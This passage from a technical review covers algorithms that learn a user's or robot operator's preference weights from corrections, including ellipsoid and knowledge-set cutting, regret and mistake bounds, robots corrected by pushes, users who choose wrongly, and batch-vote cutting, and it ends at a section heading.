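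The algorithm never rules out a parameter. θ* can lie outside any of the slabs, and the agent uses a slab only to decide how long to keep the corresponding stretch. If one wrong cut removes θ* from an ellipsoid, later ellipsoids may not contain it again. A stretch along a wrong direction only slows later movement along that direction, and the agent can remove the stretch.

The proof tracks Φ = (θ̂ − θ*)ᵀH(θ̂ − θ*), the squared distance from θ̂ to θ* as measured by H. Φ starts at no more than 1 and can't be negative.

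- The move lowers Φ by at least 2βr − β²s².
- Making the stretch raises Φ by g²/(8s²), where g = (θ* − θ̂)·v is the gap that remains after the move.
- Removing the stretch, once θ̂ has moved a distance h = 4βs² along v, lowers Φ by (g − h)²/(8s²).

The squares of g cancel, so making and removing a stretch has a net effect of

(2gh − h²)/(8s²) = βg − 2β²s².

Since g is at most r, Φ falls by at least βr between adding the stretch and removing it, and by even more if θ̂ leaves through the other side of the slab. If the stretch were not removed, the term g²/(8s²) would remain, and for a large gap it can be much greater than the gain from the move. Cai and colleagues avoid this problem by keeping every stretch small, which is why they need such short steps.

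Some stretches are never removed. Each adds at most (9/8)β²s² to Φ, and by another trace argument, their s² values sum to at most 9d. With β = 1/(3√d), they add at most 9/8 in total. So β times the total loss in the game is at most 1 + 9/8, and the user's total loss is at most 12.75√d. For ten features this is about 40. The user can lose at most 2 per round, so the bound is informative after about 20 rounds, much earlier than the bound for the cone algorithm.

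Because the agent may have to check every earlier stretch in each round, Gupta and colleagues give a variant that still moves θ̂ but skips the stretch when s² is at most (t+1)⁻⁴ in round t. The number of active stretches is then on the order of d log t. With ten features, this limit falls below the number of rounds only after about 3,000 corrections. The proof came from Colosseum, an automated research system built on the Gemini 4 base model. The researchers verified it and provide a version in Lean. They report no experiments.

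The table gives the order of each bound. The last column leaves out the time needed to find the best action under θ̂.

| Method | Published | Total loss over T rounds | Operations per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online gradient descent | 2017 | √T | d |
| Centroid of the enlarged knowledge set | 2021 | d log T | At least d⁵T³ (estimate) |
| John ellipsoid | 2021 | exp(O(d log d)) | Polynomial in d and T |
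| Online Newton step | 2025 | d log T | d² and a projection |
| Newton-type step without projection | March 2026 | d log T | d² |
| Weighted vote over all scales | August 2026 | d | Exponential in d |
| Matrix with permanent stretches | September 2026 | d | d² |
| Matrices on polynomials, randomised | September 2026 | √d on average | No polynomial bound |
| Matrix with removable stretches | October 2026 | √d | d² log T on average |

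### How much loss is unavoidable

Sakaue and colleagues proved in 2025 that every agent must incur a total loss at least on the order of d. Cai and colleagues, as well as Gupta and colleagues, attribute a lower bound of order √d to the same work. The two bounds agree when θ* is scaled to the same length in both.

In round i, the adversary offers two actions, one with feature i equal to 1 and the other with feature i equal to −1. All other features are zero. It draws the sign of each weight at random, so the agent can't predict the next sign from earlier rounds. If each weight is 1 or −1, θ* has length √d, a wrong guess adds 2 to the loss, and the expected loss over d rounds is d. Scaling θ* to length 1 makes each weight 1/√d or −1/√d and reduces the expected loss to √d. In both cases the unavoidable loss is √d times the length of θ*, and the upper bound of Gupta and colleagues is less than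 13 times that. Because their agent's total loss stays below 13√d for every T when θ* has length 1, a lower bound of order d log T can hold only for a restricted class of estimators.

Cai and colleagues show that telling the agent how much it lost would not lower this minimum. They consider a version of the game in which the agent learns r after every round, so each round places θ* on a known hyperplane. If the agent always chooses the shortest vector that lies on all these hyperplanes, it incurs a loss in at most d rounds, and its total loss is at most √d, which equals the lower bound. The agent incurs this loss because it must guess once in each new direction before it has any information about that direction.

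The bound also depends on which values θ* can take. If its weights are known to be non-negative and sum to 1, an algorithm Sakaue published in November 2026 has a bound that grows only with log d.

### Total loss and the number of mistakes

A limit on total loss also limits the number of mistakes, because each mistake adds more than ε to the total. To compare this with the ellipsoid algorithm's limit, we can take weights between −1 and 1, as Amin and colleagues do. θ* then has length at most √d, so the total loss is below 13d and there are at most 13d/ε mistakes.

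For ten features, the total-loss bound allows at most 1,300 mistakes at ε = 0.1 and 13,000 at ε = 0.01, while the ellipsoid algorithm's bound allows about 1,065 and 1,570. The ellipsoid bound is better for small tolerances because it grows with log(1/ε) instead of 1/ε. But it also grows with d², so the total-loss bound can be better when there are more features. With 100 features and ε = 0.1, the total-loss bound allows at most 13,000 mistakes, compared with about 121,000 for the ellipsoid bound.

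Dividing by ε assumes the worst case, in which every mistake is barely above the tolerance. If every mistake had a loss of at least 1, the agent with ten features could make no more than 130. The algorithm also doesn't depend on ε, so the same one works for a user who corrects only losses above 0.1 and a user who corrects every flaw. Both users will see at most 1,300 mistakes with losses above 0.1, but there is no limit on how many smaller ones the second user may correct. Which guarantee is better depends on whether the user minds the agent's poor choices more than the effort of correcting them. The centroid agent still has a much lower limit on corrections, with at most 80 and 130 mistakes in the ten-feature examples.

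### When even tiny mistakes must stop

Kitaoka counts every mismatch between the recommendation and the user's action as a mistake, however small the loss. The number of mistakes can't be bounded if these losses can be arbitrarily small, so Kitaoka assumes a uniform margin γ, meaning that some parameter θ̄ satisfies θ̄·δ ≥ γ after every possible mistake. The agent doesn't need to know θ̄, which can differ from θ*.

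A positive margin exists whenever the features are integers within fixed limits and the user's best action is always unique. There are then only finitely many possible difference vectors, and θ* gives each a positive value, so the smallest value is a margin. This margin may be very small if the user is nearly indifferent between two routes. Another θ̄ that predicts the same choices can then have a larger margin.

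Kitaoka's small-gradient skipping leaves both θ̂ and the algorithm's internal state unchanged after a correct recommendation. The online Newton step already does this, because its update depends only on δ, which is zero in such a round. Skipping therefore changes only the proof, which now counts mistakes instead of rounds. Skipping does change online gradient descent, because the step size is normally divided by the square root of the round number. After 10,000 rounds with 100 mistakes, the step is 1/100 of its original size if the agent counts rounds, but 1/10 if it counts mistakes.

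For gradient descent, a short calculation shows why the mistakes must stop. Let K be the number of mistakes, L the greatest possible length of δ and D the greatest distance between two allowed parameters. The recommendation gives θ̂·δ ≤ 0, so each mistake adds at least γ to the sum of (θ̄ − θ̂)·δ. The usual guarantee for gradient descent limits this sum to √2·LD·√K when the agent counts only mistakes. Hence

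Kγ ≤ √2·LD·√K, and so K ≤ 2L²D²/γ².

If the agent had counted all rounds, the right-hand side of the first inequality would contain √T instead of √K, and the limit on mistakes would grow with T.

The margin can be very small. For ten features that are each 0 or 1, with non-negative weights that add up to 1, Kitaoka's general formula guarantees only γ ≥ 7 × 10⁻⁹. The online Newton step could then make up to 275 billion mistakes, although its total loss would be at most about 1,900. Action sets with more structure have much larger margins. If each action is a choice of exactly five of ten items, γ is at least 0.022, and the limit falls to about 24,600 mistakes.

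The algorithm of Gupta and colleagues has a lower limit under the same assumption. Its guarantee holds for any hidden point that is consistent with the answers, and θ̄ is such a point. Each mistake adds at least γ/L to the loss in the game as measured by θ̄, and with parameters of length at most 1 this loss can't exceed 6.375√d. So

K ≤ 6.375√d·L/γ,

which gives about 2,900 mistakes for the choice of five items and 9 billion for the general case. Kitaoka's bound on the total loss is also higher than theirs, which is 64 in both examples and requires no margin.

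### When the user does not choose the best action

The bounds from Cai et al. and Gupta et al. also hold if the user chooses any action at least as good as the recommendation and the loss is measured against that action. The problem is harder if the user sometimes replaces a good recommendation with a worse action. θ* can then be on the wrong side of the hyperplane through θ̂. Let C be the sum of the distances from θ* to these hyperplanes over all rounds in which θ* is on the wrong side.

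Cai and colleagues prove a bound of O(d + C), but their agent needs to know an upper limit on C in advance. Its matrix only grows, which limits the total distance θ̂ can move. An adversary could use up that distance by pushing θ̂ away from θ* and then answer honestly forever. The agent could not get back, so it would keep losing the same amount in each round. Gupta and colleagues' agent can recover by removing stretches. They state a bound of O(√d + C) that doesn't require knowing C, but describe only the one step of the proof that changes. Working through that step gives a loss of at most 6.4√d + 3C in the game.

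Another measure of the user's errors is G, the total value the user gives up by not choosing the best action. In 2025, Sakaue and colleagues proved a bound of O(d log T + √(G·d log T)) on the agent's loss relative to the user's actual choices. *Minimax-Optimal Small-Loss Regret in Online Convex Optimization and Applications to Contextual Search* (Sakaue, 2026) improves this to O(√d + d^(1/4)·√G). With ten features, G = 400 and all constants set to 1, the new bound is about 39, whereas a bound of √d + G would be about 403. The agent's loss relative to the best available actions also includes G itself, so its bound is O(√d + G).

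Sakaue's agent runs several copies of an algorithm with removable stretches and mixes their estimates. A copy with setting q has a loss of at most on the order of √d/q + qG. The best setting is q = d^(1/4)/√G, which makes the two terms equal, but G is unknown. The agent therefore starts a new copy in rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, halving q each time. The mixture has the same order of loss as the best copy and doesn't require G or T.

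If a user gives up a little value in every round, G grows in proportion to T, and the bound grows with √T. The average loss per round, measured against the user's choices, still goes to zero, but the total no longer has a fixed limit. Sakaue obtains a fixed limit for random errors in a related problem, where the agent predicts the value of a known feature vector and a person says only whether the prediction is too high or too low. If each answer is right with probability (1 + κ)/2, independently of the others, the expected total prediction error is on the order of √d/κ² over any number of rounds. If one answer in ten is wrong, κ is 0.8 and the factor 1/κ² is about 1.6.

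## Robots corrected by a push in the right direction

In the algorithms described so far, the human answers a proposal with a complete action. A person who pushes a moving robot gives only a direction, and Jin and colleagues turn that direction into a cut. Their robot stores the exact knowledge set, which never grows, so it updates after every correction and needs no rule for skipping updates.

### From a push to a half-space

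A robot's motion follows from its inputs, such as the motor torques at each time step. Write u for the whole sequence of inputs and x(u) for the features of the resulting motion, added up over time. The human values the motion at θ*·x(u) + R(u), where R is a known task reward, typically for ending near a target. (Jin and colleagues minimise a cost instead, which reverses the signs.)

A push a changes the inputs at one time step. The method assumes that the value starts to rise as the inputs move from u in the direction of a. If δ is the rate at which the features change along a, and ρ the rate at which R changes, this means

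θ*·δ + ρ > 0.

Here δ is the difference vector for a tiny correction, divided by the size of that correction. The robot chose u to maximise the value under its estimate θ̂, so to first order no small change to the inputs affects that value, and θ̂·δ + ρ = 0. Subtracting gives

(θ* − θ̂)·δ > 0.

The cutting plane therefore passes exactly through θ̂, so a directional correction never allows a deep cut, whereas a complete alternative action can if it contradicts the estimate by a wide margin.

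For example, suppose a plant stands on a robot's straight route, and the robot passes u metres to the right of it. The only feature is the distance u, and the task reward is −u², a penalty for the detour. The best detour for a weight θ is θ/2. A robot with θ̂ = 0.4 passes 0.2 metres from the plant, while a person with θ* = 1 wants 0.5 metres and pushes the robot to the right. The push changes the feature at a rate of 1 and the task reward at a rate of −0.4, so the robot learns that θ* > 0.4 and discards every weight up to its own estimate.

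In a real robot, one push affects all later states. The robot linearises its dynamics around the planned motion, carries the small change caused by the push forward in time, and adds up the resulting changes in the features. This requires a differentiable model of the dynamics and an interface that translates the push into the robot's inputs, such as converting a force on an arm's hand into joint torques. The calculation uses the planned motion, so it doesn't account for errors in how the robot carries out the plan.

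### Why a direction is easier to give than a distance

Earlier methods for learning from physical corrections assume that the corrected motion is itself better than the original, which limits how far the person may push. When the robot passes 0.2 metres from the plant, any shift to the right of less than 0.6 metres is an improvement, but when it passes at 0.45 metres, the shift must be less than 0.1 metres. Overcorrecting therefore becomes easier as the robot improves. In both cases, "right" is still the correct direction, however hard the person pushes.

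With many inputs, a push is valid if its direction is less than 90° from the one in which the value rises fastest. Valid directions fill half of the input space at every stage of learning, so a random push would be valid half the time. If a push is invalid, the opposite push is almost always valid. The half share describes how wide a range of valid pushes people can choose from, not how often they choose one.

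If the value is a concave function of the inputs, every shift that improves the motion also points in a valid direction, so the directional assumption is strictly weaker than the earlier one.

### The algorithm

1. The robot starts with a box of weights that is certain to contain θ*.
2. It finds the maximum-volume inscribed ellipsoid of the knowledge set and takes the centre as θ̂.
3. It plans the best motion under θ̂ and starts to execute it.
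4. When the person pushes, the robot computes δ and ρ along the planned motion. If the person pushes several times during one run, it averages the pushes first.
5. It intersects the knowledge set with the new half-space and returns to step 2.

In the experiments, the robot restarts the task after each update. Jin and colleagues also describe a version that replans from wherever the robot is when the person pushes it.

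Their convergence theorem uses the volume factor 1 − 1/d, which fails for two features, as shown earlier. If all weights start between −B and B, the volume of the knowledge set falls to that of a cube with half-side r after at most

K = d·ln(B/r) / (−ln(1 − 1/d))

corrections. For a simulated pendulum with four weights between 0 and 5 and r = 0.1, they obtain a limit of 55. The formula treats that box as if it ran from −5 to 5, and using its true volume lowers the limit to 45.

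Jin and colleagues treat r as an indicator of the distance between θ̂ and θ*, but the volume doesn't limit this distance. In the pendulum example, 19 pushes that concern only one weight would shrink the volume enough to meet the stopping condition, and the other three weights could still be anywhere between 0 and 5. They object that regret bounds don't show convergence to θ*, but the same objection therefore applies to their own bound unless the pushes are varied. In their simulations the estimate did converge to θ*, probably because the pushes came at random times and gave many different δ.

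The exact knowledge set takes more memory than an enclosing ellipsoid. With seven features, the ellipsoid needs 35 numbers, while the knowledge set needs 14 for the starting box and eight more for each correction, or 94 after ten corrections. The knowledge set also takes more computation, but this hardly matters in practice. When Xie and colleagues used the same centre with 20 features, each update took about 0.15 seconds.

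### Two games and a quadrotor

Jin and colleagues recruited 17 volunteers from Purdue University's College of Engineering, five of whom had no background in robotics. In one game, a two-joint robot arm had to reach a target without hitting an obstacle. In the other, a simulated quadrotor had to fly through a gate and land. The volunteers used a keyboard to correct the robots, which had no information about the obstacle or the gate.

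The baseline was an update from earlier work on coactive learning and physical corrections. It constructs the motion the person presumably intended, then shifts θ̂ by a small multiple of the difference in features between the intended and planned motions. This update depends on the size of the push, so the game recorded how long the participant held the key down. Each participant played five rounds of each game with each method, in a balanced order and without knowing which one they were using. A round counted as a failure if the robot hadn't succeeded within 20 corrections for the arm or 15 for the quadrotor.

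| Game | Method | Success rate | Corrections per successful round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm | Direction only | 97.6% | 3.7 |
| Robot arm | Baseline | 80.0% | 11.2 |
| Quadrotor | Direction only | 94% | 3.3 |
| Quadrotor | Baseline | 82% | 12.2 |

The reduction in the number of corrections is large compared with the variation between participants. The difference in success rates is less certain, especially for the quadrotor. Jin and colleagues report p = 0.032 for the quadrotor, but the test that reproduces their other results gives about 0.05 when applied to the printed means and standard deviations.

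While learning how to correct the robot, participants lost no early rounds with the directional method, compared with an average of 0.8 in the arm game and 0.2 in the quadrotor game with the baseline. Holding a key for the right fraction of a second is an awkward way to express force, so the baseline might do better when people can push the robot by hand.

One recorded quadrotor round looks much like a binary search. The reward weight on height could be anywhere from −8 to 8, and the estimate started at 0. The participant pressed "up" twice during the first flight, and the estimate rose to 4. The quadrotor then flew too high, the participant pressed "down", and the estimate fell to 1.9. After two more corrections, which tilted the quadrotor sideways, it flew through the gate.

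The robots succeeded before the corrections had narrowed down θ* very much. If each correction halves the volume of the knowledge set, about a tenth of it is left after 3.3 corrections. With seven features, a box shrunk evenly to a tenth of its volume is still 72% as wide in every direction. In the pendulum simulation, too, the motion converged after about ten corrections, while the weights took about 20.

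The features were also limited to the robot's joint angles or position, the squares of these, and its control effort. None measured the distance to the obstacle, so the robot could only learn weights that happened to produce a safe route. If someone moved the gate, the quadrotor would need new corrections.

The researchers then tested the method on a real quadrotor, a small Parrot Mambo. The user was not one of the researchers and had practised in the simulated game. On the first flight the quadrotor passed to the right of the gate, and the user pushed it left. On the second it flew too low, and the user pushed it up. On the third it came too close to the left post and stopped automatically, but the user had already pushed it right, so the correction still counted. The fourth flight went through the gate and reached the target. The test was a single run by one person, with no baseline.

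### Learning a safety limit with two cuts

In the study by Xie and colleagues, the robot is given its task but isn't told which motions the person considers safe. Using model predictive control (MPC), it plans a short way ahead, carries out the first step and then plans again.

Each θ gives a planned motion a safety margin m_θ = m₀ + θ·x, and the motion is safe if the margin is positive. The term m₀ is known, which fixes the scale of θ. The robot chooses its plan to maximise

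R + γ·ln m_θ.

The logarithm falls without bound as the margin approaches zero, which keeps the plan within the limit. The smaller the constant γ, the closer the robot goes to that limit.

Let m′_θ be the rate at which the margin changes along a push. Xie and colleagues assume that the push improves the combined objective under the person's own θ*, so

ρ + γ·m′_θ*/m_θ* ≥ 0.

The margin appears in the denominator, so the closer the robot is to the limit, the more the person's push has to favour safety over progress. Multiplying by m_θ* gives

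ρ·m_θ* + γ·m′_θ* ≥ 0.

The margin and its rate of change are both linear in θ, so this is a half-space, and its boundary passes through θ̂ for the same reason as before.

The multiplication is valid only if m_θ* > 0, and this condition defines a second half-space. The condition reflects the assumption that people correct a robot before it becomes unsafe, since correcting a vehicle after a crash is useless. Cutting with this half-space never removes θ̂, because the robot's own plan is always safe under θ̂.

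For example, a robot might gain one unit of reward for each metre it moves forward but be forbidden to cross a line at an unknown distance w. The margin of a plan that stops at u is w − u. With γ = 0.2, the robot plans to stop 0.2 metres before its estimate of the line, so if it estimates w = 2, it plans to stop at 1.8 metres. A backward push implies that w ≤ 2, and the second cut adds that w > 1.8, so one correction locates the line to within 20 centimetres.

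The second cut is also risky. If the line is really at 1.7 metres, the plan already crosses it, and the cut removes the true value. The assumption covers the robot's plan, not just its current position. In Xie and colleagues' drone game, the constraint covers the plan only from the fifth step onwards. A participant who reacted to a plan that ran into the gate could therefore violate the assumption while the drone was still safely in front of the gate.

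### A limit on corrections, and a test for failure

Xie and colleagues assume that the person is satisfied with a whole range of parameters, which contains a ball of radius r, and that every correction is consistent with all of them. No cut then removes any of the ball, which has the same role as the small cube around θ* in the proof by Amin and colleagues. The number of corrections is at most

K = ln(V₀/V_r) / (−ln(1 − 1/d)),

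rounded up, where V₀ is the volume of the starting box and V_r the volume of the ball. Nobody knows r in advance, so the designer has to guess it, and a smaller guess raises the limit.

The researchers' pendulum simulation has two weights between −6 and 2, and r = 0.02. They calculate a limit of 17.28 corrections, but they leave out the factor π in the area of the disc. With π included, the formula gives 15.6. Neither figure is a guarantee, because the volume factor isn't valid for two features. Zhou's result on inscribed ellipsoids gives a valid limit of 30. In all ten runs, the estimate came within 0.02 of θ* after at most 17 corrections.

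The starting box may also be too small to contain any acceptable parameter. Jin and colleagues suggest enlarging the box if the final motion is unsatisfactory. Xie and colleagues prove that the algorithm can detect this problem, because the knowledge set then shrinks towards the boundary of the box.

Suppose instead that a point p well inside the box remained after every cut. The acceptable ball outside the box also lies in all the half-spaces. Half-spaces are convex, so every segment from p to the ball lies in them too. Near p, these segments fill a region with positive volume inside the box. But the volume of the knowledge set goes to zero, so no such p exists.

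After K − 1 corrections, the algorithm checks whether θ̂ is within a small threshold of any face of the box, and reports a failure if it is. In a simulation where the true weights were 0.6 and 1 but the box ended at 0.8, the estimate moved steadily towards the boundary and the algorithm stopped after seven corrections.

The check can also give a false alarm if the acceptable parameters lie just inside the boundary. More importantly, the theorem assumes that an acceptable parameter exists, so the check can detect a box that is too small but not a missing feature. If no parameter fits the person's corrections, the half-spaces may have no point in common, leaving the knowledge set empty, or the robot may settle on a poor estimate in the middle of the box.

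### Tests of the safety method

In the pendulum simulation, the method needed an average of 11.8 corrections, compared with 240 for a baseline that adjusts θ̂ until the predicted gradient matches the push. This probably overstates the advantage, because the simulated pushes contained only the sign of the gradient, and the baseline was therefore matching the wrong size. Choosing a random point in the knowledge set instead of the ellipsoid's centre took an average of 11.9 corrections, so with two weights, using the centre hardly changed the average, but it did reduce the variation between runs.

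Fifteen participants from Arizona State University then played two simulation games, with ten trials of each. They taught a drone to fly through a gate and a robot arm to reach through a narrow slot. Each game had 20 weights to learn, each multiplying a bump-shaped function centred on a different position or angle. A trial failed if it took more than 25 corrections or the participant gave up. Participants succeeded in 89.3% of trials in both games, with an average of 15.7 corrections for the drone and 16.5 for the arm.

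The same people also taught a real Franka robot arm to pour water into a sink as it moved past, by pushing the arm by hand. The researchers sealed the watering pot during the lessons, and a trial succeeded if the arm afterwards poured more than 50 grams into the sink. The success rate was 84%, with an average of 6.9 corrections. Neither the games nor the pouring task included a baseline, so these results show that people can use the method but not that it is better than others.

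The drone also learned a limit that matched the top of the gate but not the bottom. All the targets were above the gate, so the drone kept approaching the top edge, and the participants' corrections concerned that edge. Xie and colleagues expect the drone to fail if the target is below the gate, and they recommend more varied targets during training.

### When a push does not lead uphill

Both methods depend on the value rising from the start of the push. But a person may push a robot towards a better motion that lies beyond a worse one.

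Suppose the robot can pass the plant on either side, so the feature is the distance |u|. It passes 0.2 metres to the left, with θ̂ = 0.4 as before. The person wants it to pass on the right and pushes it that way. The first few centimetres of the push bring the robot closer to the plant, so δ = −1 and ρ = 0.4, and the cut keeps only weights below 0.4, which removes θ* = 1. The robot infers that the person cares less about the plant, and it will pass even closer next time.

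Jin and colleagues answer that their method can handle several locally optimal motions, as long as all the corrections aim at the same one. The example meets this condition, because the person always aims for the route 0.5 metres to the right of the plant, but every push is still invalid while the robot plans a route on the left. Both teams only require the assumption to hold on average over several pushes, but averaging doesn't help when every push has the same error.

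Jin and colleagues' experiments hardly test this objection, since their features don't include distance to an obstacle. The bump-shaped functions in the safety study are more likely to cause the problem, because a push can take the robot over a bump before it reaches a safer position.

Adding u itself as a feature, with its own weight, would solve part of the problem, because the robot could then attribute the push to a preference for passing on the right. But the push is valid only if the person values each metre to the right at more than 0.6, enough to outweigh the initial loss of distance from the plant. If the preference is weaker, the robot would still draw the wrong conclusion from the push.

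## What happens when the human chooses wrongly

A robot that draws the wrong conclusion from a push discards the person's true weights. The same happens when a person picks the worse of two complete options, and an agent that stores the exact knowledge set can't recover those weights.

Suppose the navigation service's user has the true weights (−1, −0.6), so avoiding a turn is worth 0.6 minutes. The service knows that both weights are negative. Each choice sets a lower or upper limit on how many minutes avoiding a turn is worth.

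1. The user accepts four more minutes to avoid nine turns, so δ = (4, −9). The service keeps prices of at least 0.44.
2. The user misreads the map and accepts three more minutes to avoid four turns, so δ = (3, −4). By the user's own weights this is a loss of 0.6. The service keeps prices of at least 0.75, which removes θ*.
3. The user saves five minutes by accepting six more turns, so δ = (−5, 6). This choice is correct, and the service keeps prices of at most 0.83.

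The service now estimates that one turn is as bad for the user as 0.75 to 0.83 extra minutes. The three choices are consistent, so there is no sign that one was wrong. Later choices can only remove more parameters, so θ* remains excluded. If the user then correctly chooses to save two minutes by accepting three more turns, a turn can be equivalent to at most 0.67 minutes, and only the zero vector fits all four choices. The error can now be detected but not located, because dropping either the second or the fourth choice makes the other three consistent.

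Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting*, prove that a single false answer removes θ* from every later knowledge set. If a person chooses wrongly one time in ten, a false answer is more likely than not within seven choices. Krishnamurthy, Lykouris and colleagues (2020), in *Contextual Search in the Presence of Irrational Agents*, warn of the same problem in pricing algorithms and add that yes-or-no feedback makes it hard to recover.

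An enclosing ellipsoid is slightly more tolerant of a wrong choice because it extends beyond the half it has to cover. In the earlier example with two cuts of the unit disc, suppose the second cut was wrong because the true second weight is negative. The new disc still contains a true parameter of (0.5, −0.3), but not one of (0.5, −0.5). Later cuts in other directions can stretch the ellipsoid back over a θ* that was cut off, but the agent can't rely on this.

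### Users who are still learning their own tastes

*Learning from a Learning User for Optimal Recommendations* deals with people who choose wrongly at first because they lack experience, such as someone new to a category of films. In each round, a system recommends two items, and the user picks one, tries it and finds out how good it is. These errors can persist, because a user who underrates an unfamiliar item doesn't pick it and so never finds out that it is good.

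Let M be a d × d matrix that records the user's experience. It is the sum of aaᵀ over all items a that the user has tried, plus a starting matrix for experience from before. The quantity

u(x) = √(xᵀM⁻¹x)

measures how unfamiliar the user is with the direction x. If x has length 1 and the user has tried n items equal to x, then u(x) is at most 1/√n.

In round t, the user's estimate of the value of x can be off by up to A·g·t^γ·u(x), where A is a constant and g is larger if this limit must hold with higher probability. The user can also add or subtract up to A·t^γ·u(x) out of curiosity or caution. The exponent γ measures how slowly the user learns. For a user who fits a linear model to past experience by least squares, γ can be as close to zero as we like. At γ = 1/2, the errors may never shrink, because u(x) falls no faster than 1/√t.

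If the user picks a over b, and δ = a − b, these limits imply that

θ*·δ ≥ −s, where s = A·t^γ·(u(a) + u(b) + g·u(δ)).

The user may pick the worse item, but only if it is worse by at most s, so the system can move the cut back by s and be confident of keeping θ*. In the route example, s = 0.6 is just enough. With the weight on minutes fixed at −1, the second choice now keeps prices of at least 0.6 instead of 0.75. The other cuts also move back, and the four choices together leave prices from 0.6 to 0.87.

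### Noise-Robust Active Ellipsoid Search

The algorithm built on this idea is called Noise-Robust Active Ellipsoid Search, or RAES. Each round goes as follows.

1. The system finds the two longest axes of its ellipsoid, and a direction in the plane of these axes that is perpendicular to the centre c.
2. It looks for two items whose difference δ points in that direction and computes the depth of the cut, α = −s/√(δᵀPδ). If no pair has exactly the right difference, it adds a small extra allowance to s.
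3. If α is at least −1/(kd), where k is a constant above 1, it recommends the pair and makes a shallow cut of depth α after the user chooses.
4. Otherwise it recommends a different pair that gives the user useful experience, and it skips the update.
5. After T₀ rounds it stops learning and recommends the best item under its estimate.

(The paper's prose states the condition in step 3 the wrong way round, but its algorithm and proof use this version.)

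Step 1 is a compromise between two aims. The plane should cut across the ellipsoid's widest direction, since repeated cuts in other directions would stretch the ellipsoid. It should also pass through the centre, c, before the system moves it back. There is no task reward, so the plane passes through the origin, and it contains c only if δ is perpendicular to c. The longest axis usually isn't perpendicular to c, but the plane spanned by the two longest axes always contains a direction that is.

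The ellipsoid gradually turns into a needle that points along θ*. Its long axis never shrinks to nothing, because choices can't reveal the length of θ*, but all the others do. The system therefore uses the direction of the longest axis as its estimate, instead of the centre. (An axis points both ways, so an implementation has to pick the end that agrees with the user's choices.) If the user always chooses correctly and the items fill a ball, the distance between the estimate and θ* after T choices is at most

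2√(d−1)·exp(2/d − T/(2d²)),

with both vectors scaled to length 1. For ten features, 859 choices guarantee a distance of 0.1.

The constant k determines how much error the system tolerates in a cut. With five features, a central cut removes 9.6% of the ellipsoid's volume. The shallowest allowed cut removes 2.5% with k = 2, but only 0.02% with k = 1.05, the value in the paper's experiments. A small k lets the system start cutting earlier, but the first cuts may remove almost no volume.

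### Giving the user experience first

When the user's judgement is too unreliable for a cut, RAES recommends two items that share a large component in the direction the user knows least and differ in the direction the user knows best. The user then learns about the unfamiliar direction whichever item they try. The components have lengths in the ratio 4 to 3. The algorithm's listing puts the larger component in the familiar direction, but the proof requires it to be in the unfamiliar direction.

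The user may need a lot of experience before the system can make a cut. In an example with five features, k = 1.05, γ = 0, A = 1 and g = 1.5, the two items are opposite vectors of length 1 and the ellipsoid starts as the unit ball. The system can't make its first cut until the user has experience equivalent to about 175 items that point exactly along δ. This number grows with the inverse square of the ellipsoid's width along δ, so a cut requires about 17,500 such items once the ellipsoid is a tenth as wide in that direction.

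This also explains the regret, which here includes the loss from both recommended items. The first T₀ rounds can have a loss of order T₀. By then the user's errors have fallen to the order of T^γ/√T₀, and so has the error in the system's estimate, leaving out factors of d. The paper assumes that the available items fill a rounded shape such as a ball, in which a small error in the estimate moves the recommended item only slightly. The loss in each later round is then proportional to the square of the estimate's error, and the total is on the order of

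T₀ + T·T^(2γ)/T₀.

The two terms are equal when T₀ = T^(1/2+γ). With the factors of d included, the regret is on the order of d²·T^(1/2+γ), ignoring logarithms. Running 100 times as many rounds therefore multiplies the bound by 10 if γ = 0 and by about 25 if γ = 0.2. At γ = 1/2, the bound would also grow by a factor of 100, so the system would gain nothing from learning.

Some growth in regret with T is unavoidable. For large enough T, every system has an expected regret of at least 0.034·(d − 1)·√T for some θ*, even if the user learns quickly. The paper leaves open whether the extra factor T^γ is also necessary.

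*Learning from Imperfect Human Feedback* (Cheng, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a later study that shares two authors with the paper, suggests that the RAES bound's growth in T is unavoidable. In its setting, an adversary chooses the user's error in each comparison, but the error must shrink in proportion to t^(ρ−1). The study proves that every algorithm can have regret on the order of d·max(√T, T^ρ), even if it knows ρ, and gives an algorithm that matches this up to logarithmic factors. The errors of a RAES user who gains experience in every direction shrink like t^(γ−1/2), which corresponds to ρ = γ + 1/2 and gives the same power of T as the RAES bound.

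The match isn't a proof, because Cheng and colleagues assume that the user's utility is strongly concave instead of linear, and their user chooses partly at random. Still, the errors also sum to order T^ρ. It seems that the total error determines the regret, and that an agent gains little from knowing that the errors will shrink.

The experiments with RAES used only simulated users, whose available items filled a ball, and averaged each result over ten runs. Over 10,000 rounds with five features, regret was lowest for users who began with experience in every direction, but starting with less experience increased it only slightly. As expected, regret rose with γ.

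RAES then had lower regret than three existing algorithms, although with 10 or 20 features its advantage took longer to appear. Doubler and Sparring, which rely on a method that assumes random errors, failed. The third, Dueling Bandit Gradient Descent, compares its best item so far with a random neighbour and moves if the user prefers the neighbour. It did fairly well with experienced users but much worse when users knew little about some directions, because it cannot give them experience. The comparison favours RAES because the simulated users followed the model that RAES assumes.

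### Letting a batch of answers vote

Moving a cut back doesn't help against a slip such as clicking the wrong button, because the chosen option can then be worse by any amount. Xie and colleagues instead assume a limit on how many answers can be false. In their method, hypothesis space batch cutting, a person compares N pairs of robot motions before the algorithm removes any parameters.

The method asks about a pair only if the remaining candidate rewards disagree about it, so that either answer rules some of them out. For answer j, let f_j(θ) be the value under θ of the motion the person chose minus the value of the other one. With a linear reward this is θ·δ. After each batch, every answer gives one vote to each θ that agrees with it:

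V(θ) = Σ_j H(f_j(θ)),

where H is 1 for zero or a positive number and 0 for a negative one. An ordinary cut keeps only the parameters with all N votes. A conservative cut keeps those with at least N − m, where m is the largest number of false answers that the designer expects in a batch. As long as no batch contains more than m false answers, θ* is safe, because it gets a vote from every true one.

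For example, the four route choices can form one batch with m = 1. The true price of 0.6 contradicts only the second choice, so it gets three votes and is kept. All prices from 0.44 to 0.67 and from 0.75 to 0.83 are also kept, while every other price gets two votes and is removed. The kept set has a gap, so it isn't convex even though the reward is linear. An agent that replaced this set with an ellipsoid would therefore put back many of the parameters that the vote removed.

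A conservative cut also removes fewer candidates than an ordinary one. Suppose every question divides the remaining candidates in half, independently of the other questions. After ten answers, an ordinary cut leaves about 0.1% of the candidates, while a conservative cut with m = 2 leaves 5.5%. Reducing the share below 0.1% with m = 2 takes 18 answers in a single batch.

### What the guarantee assumes about false answers

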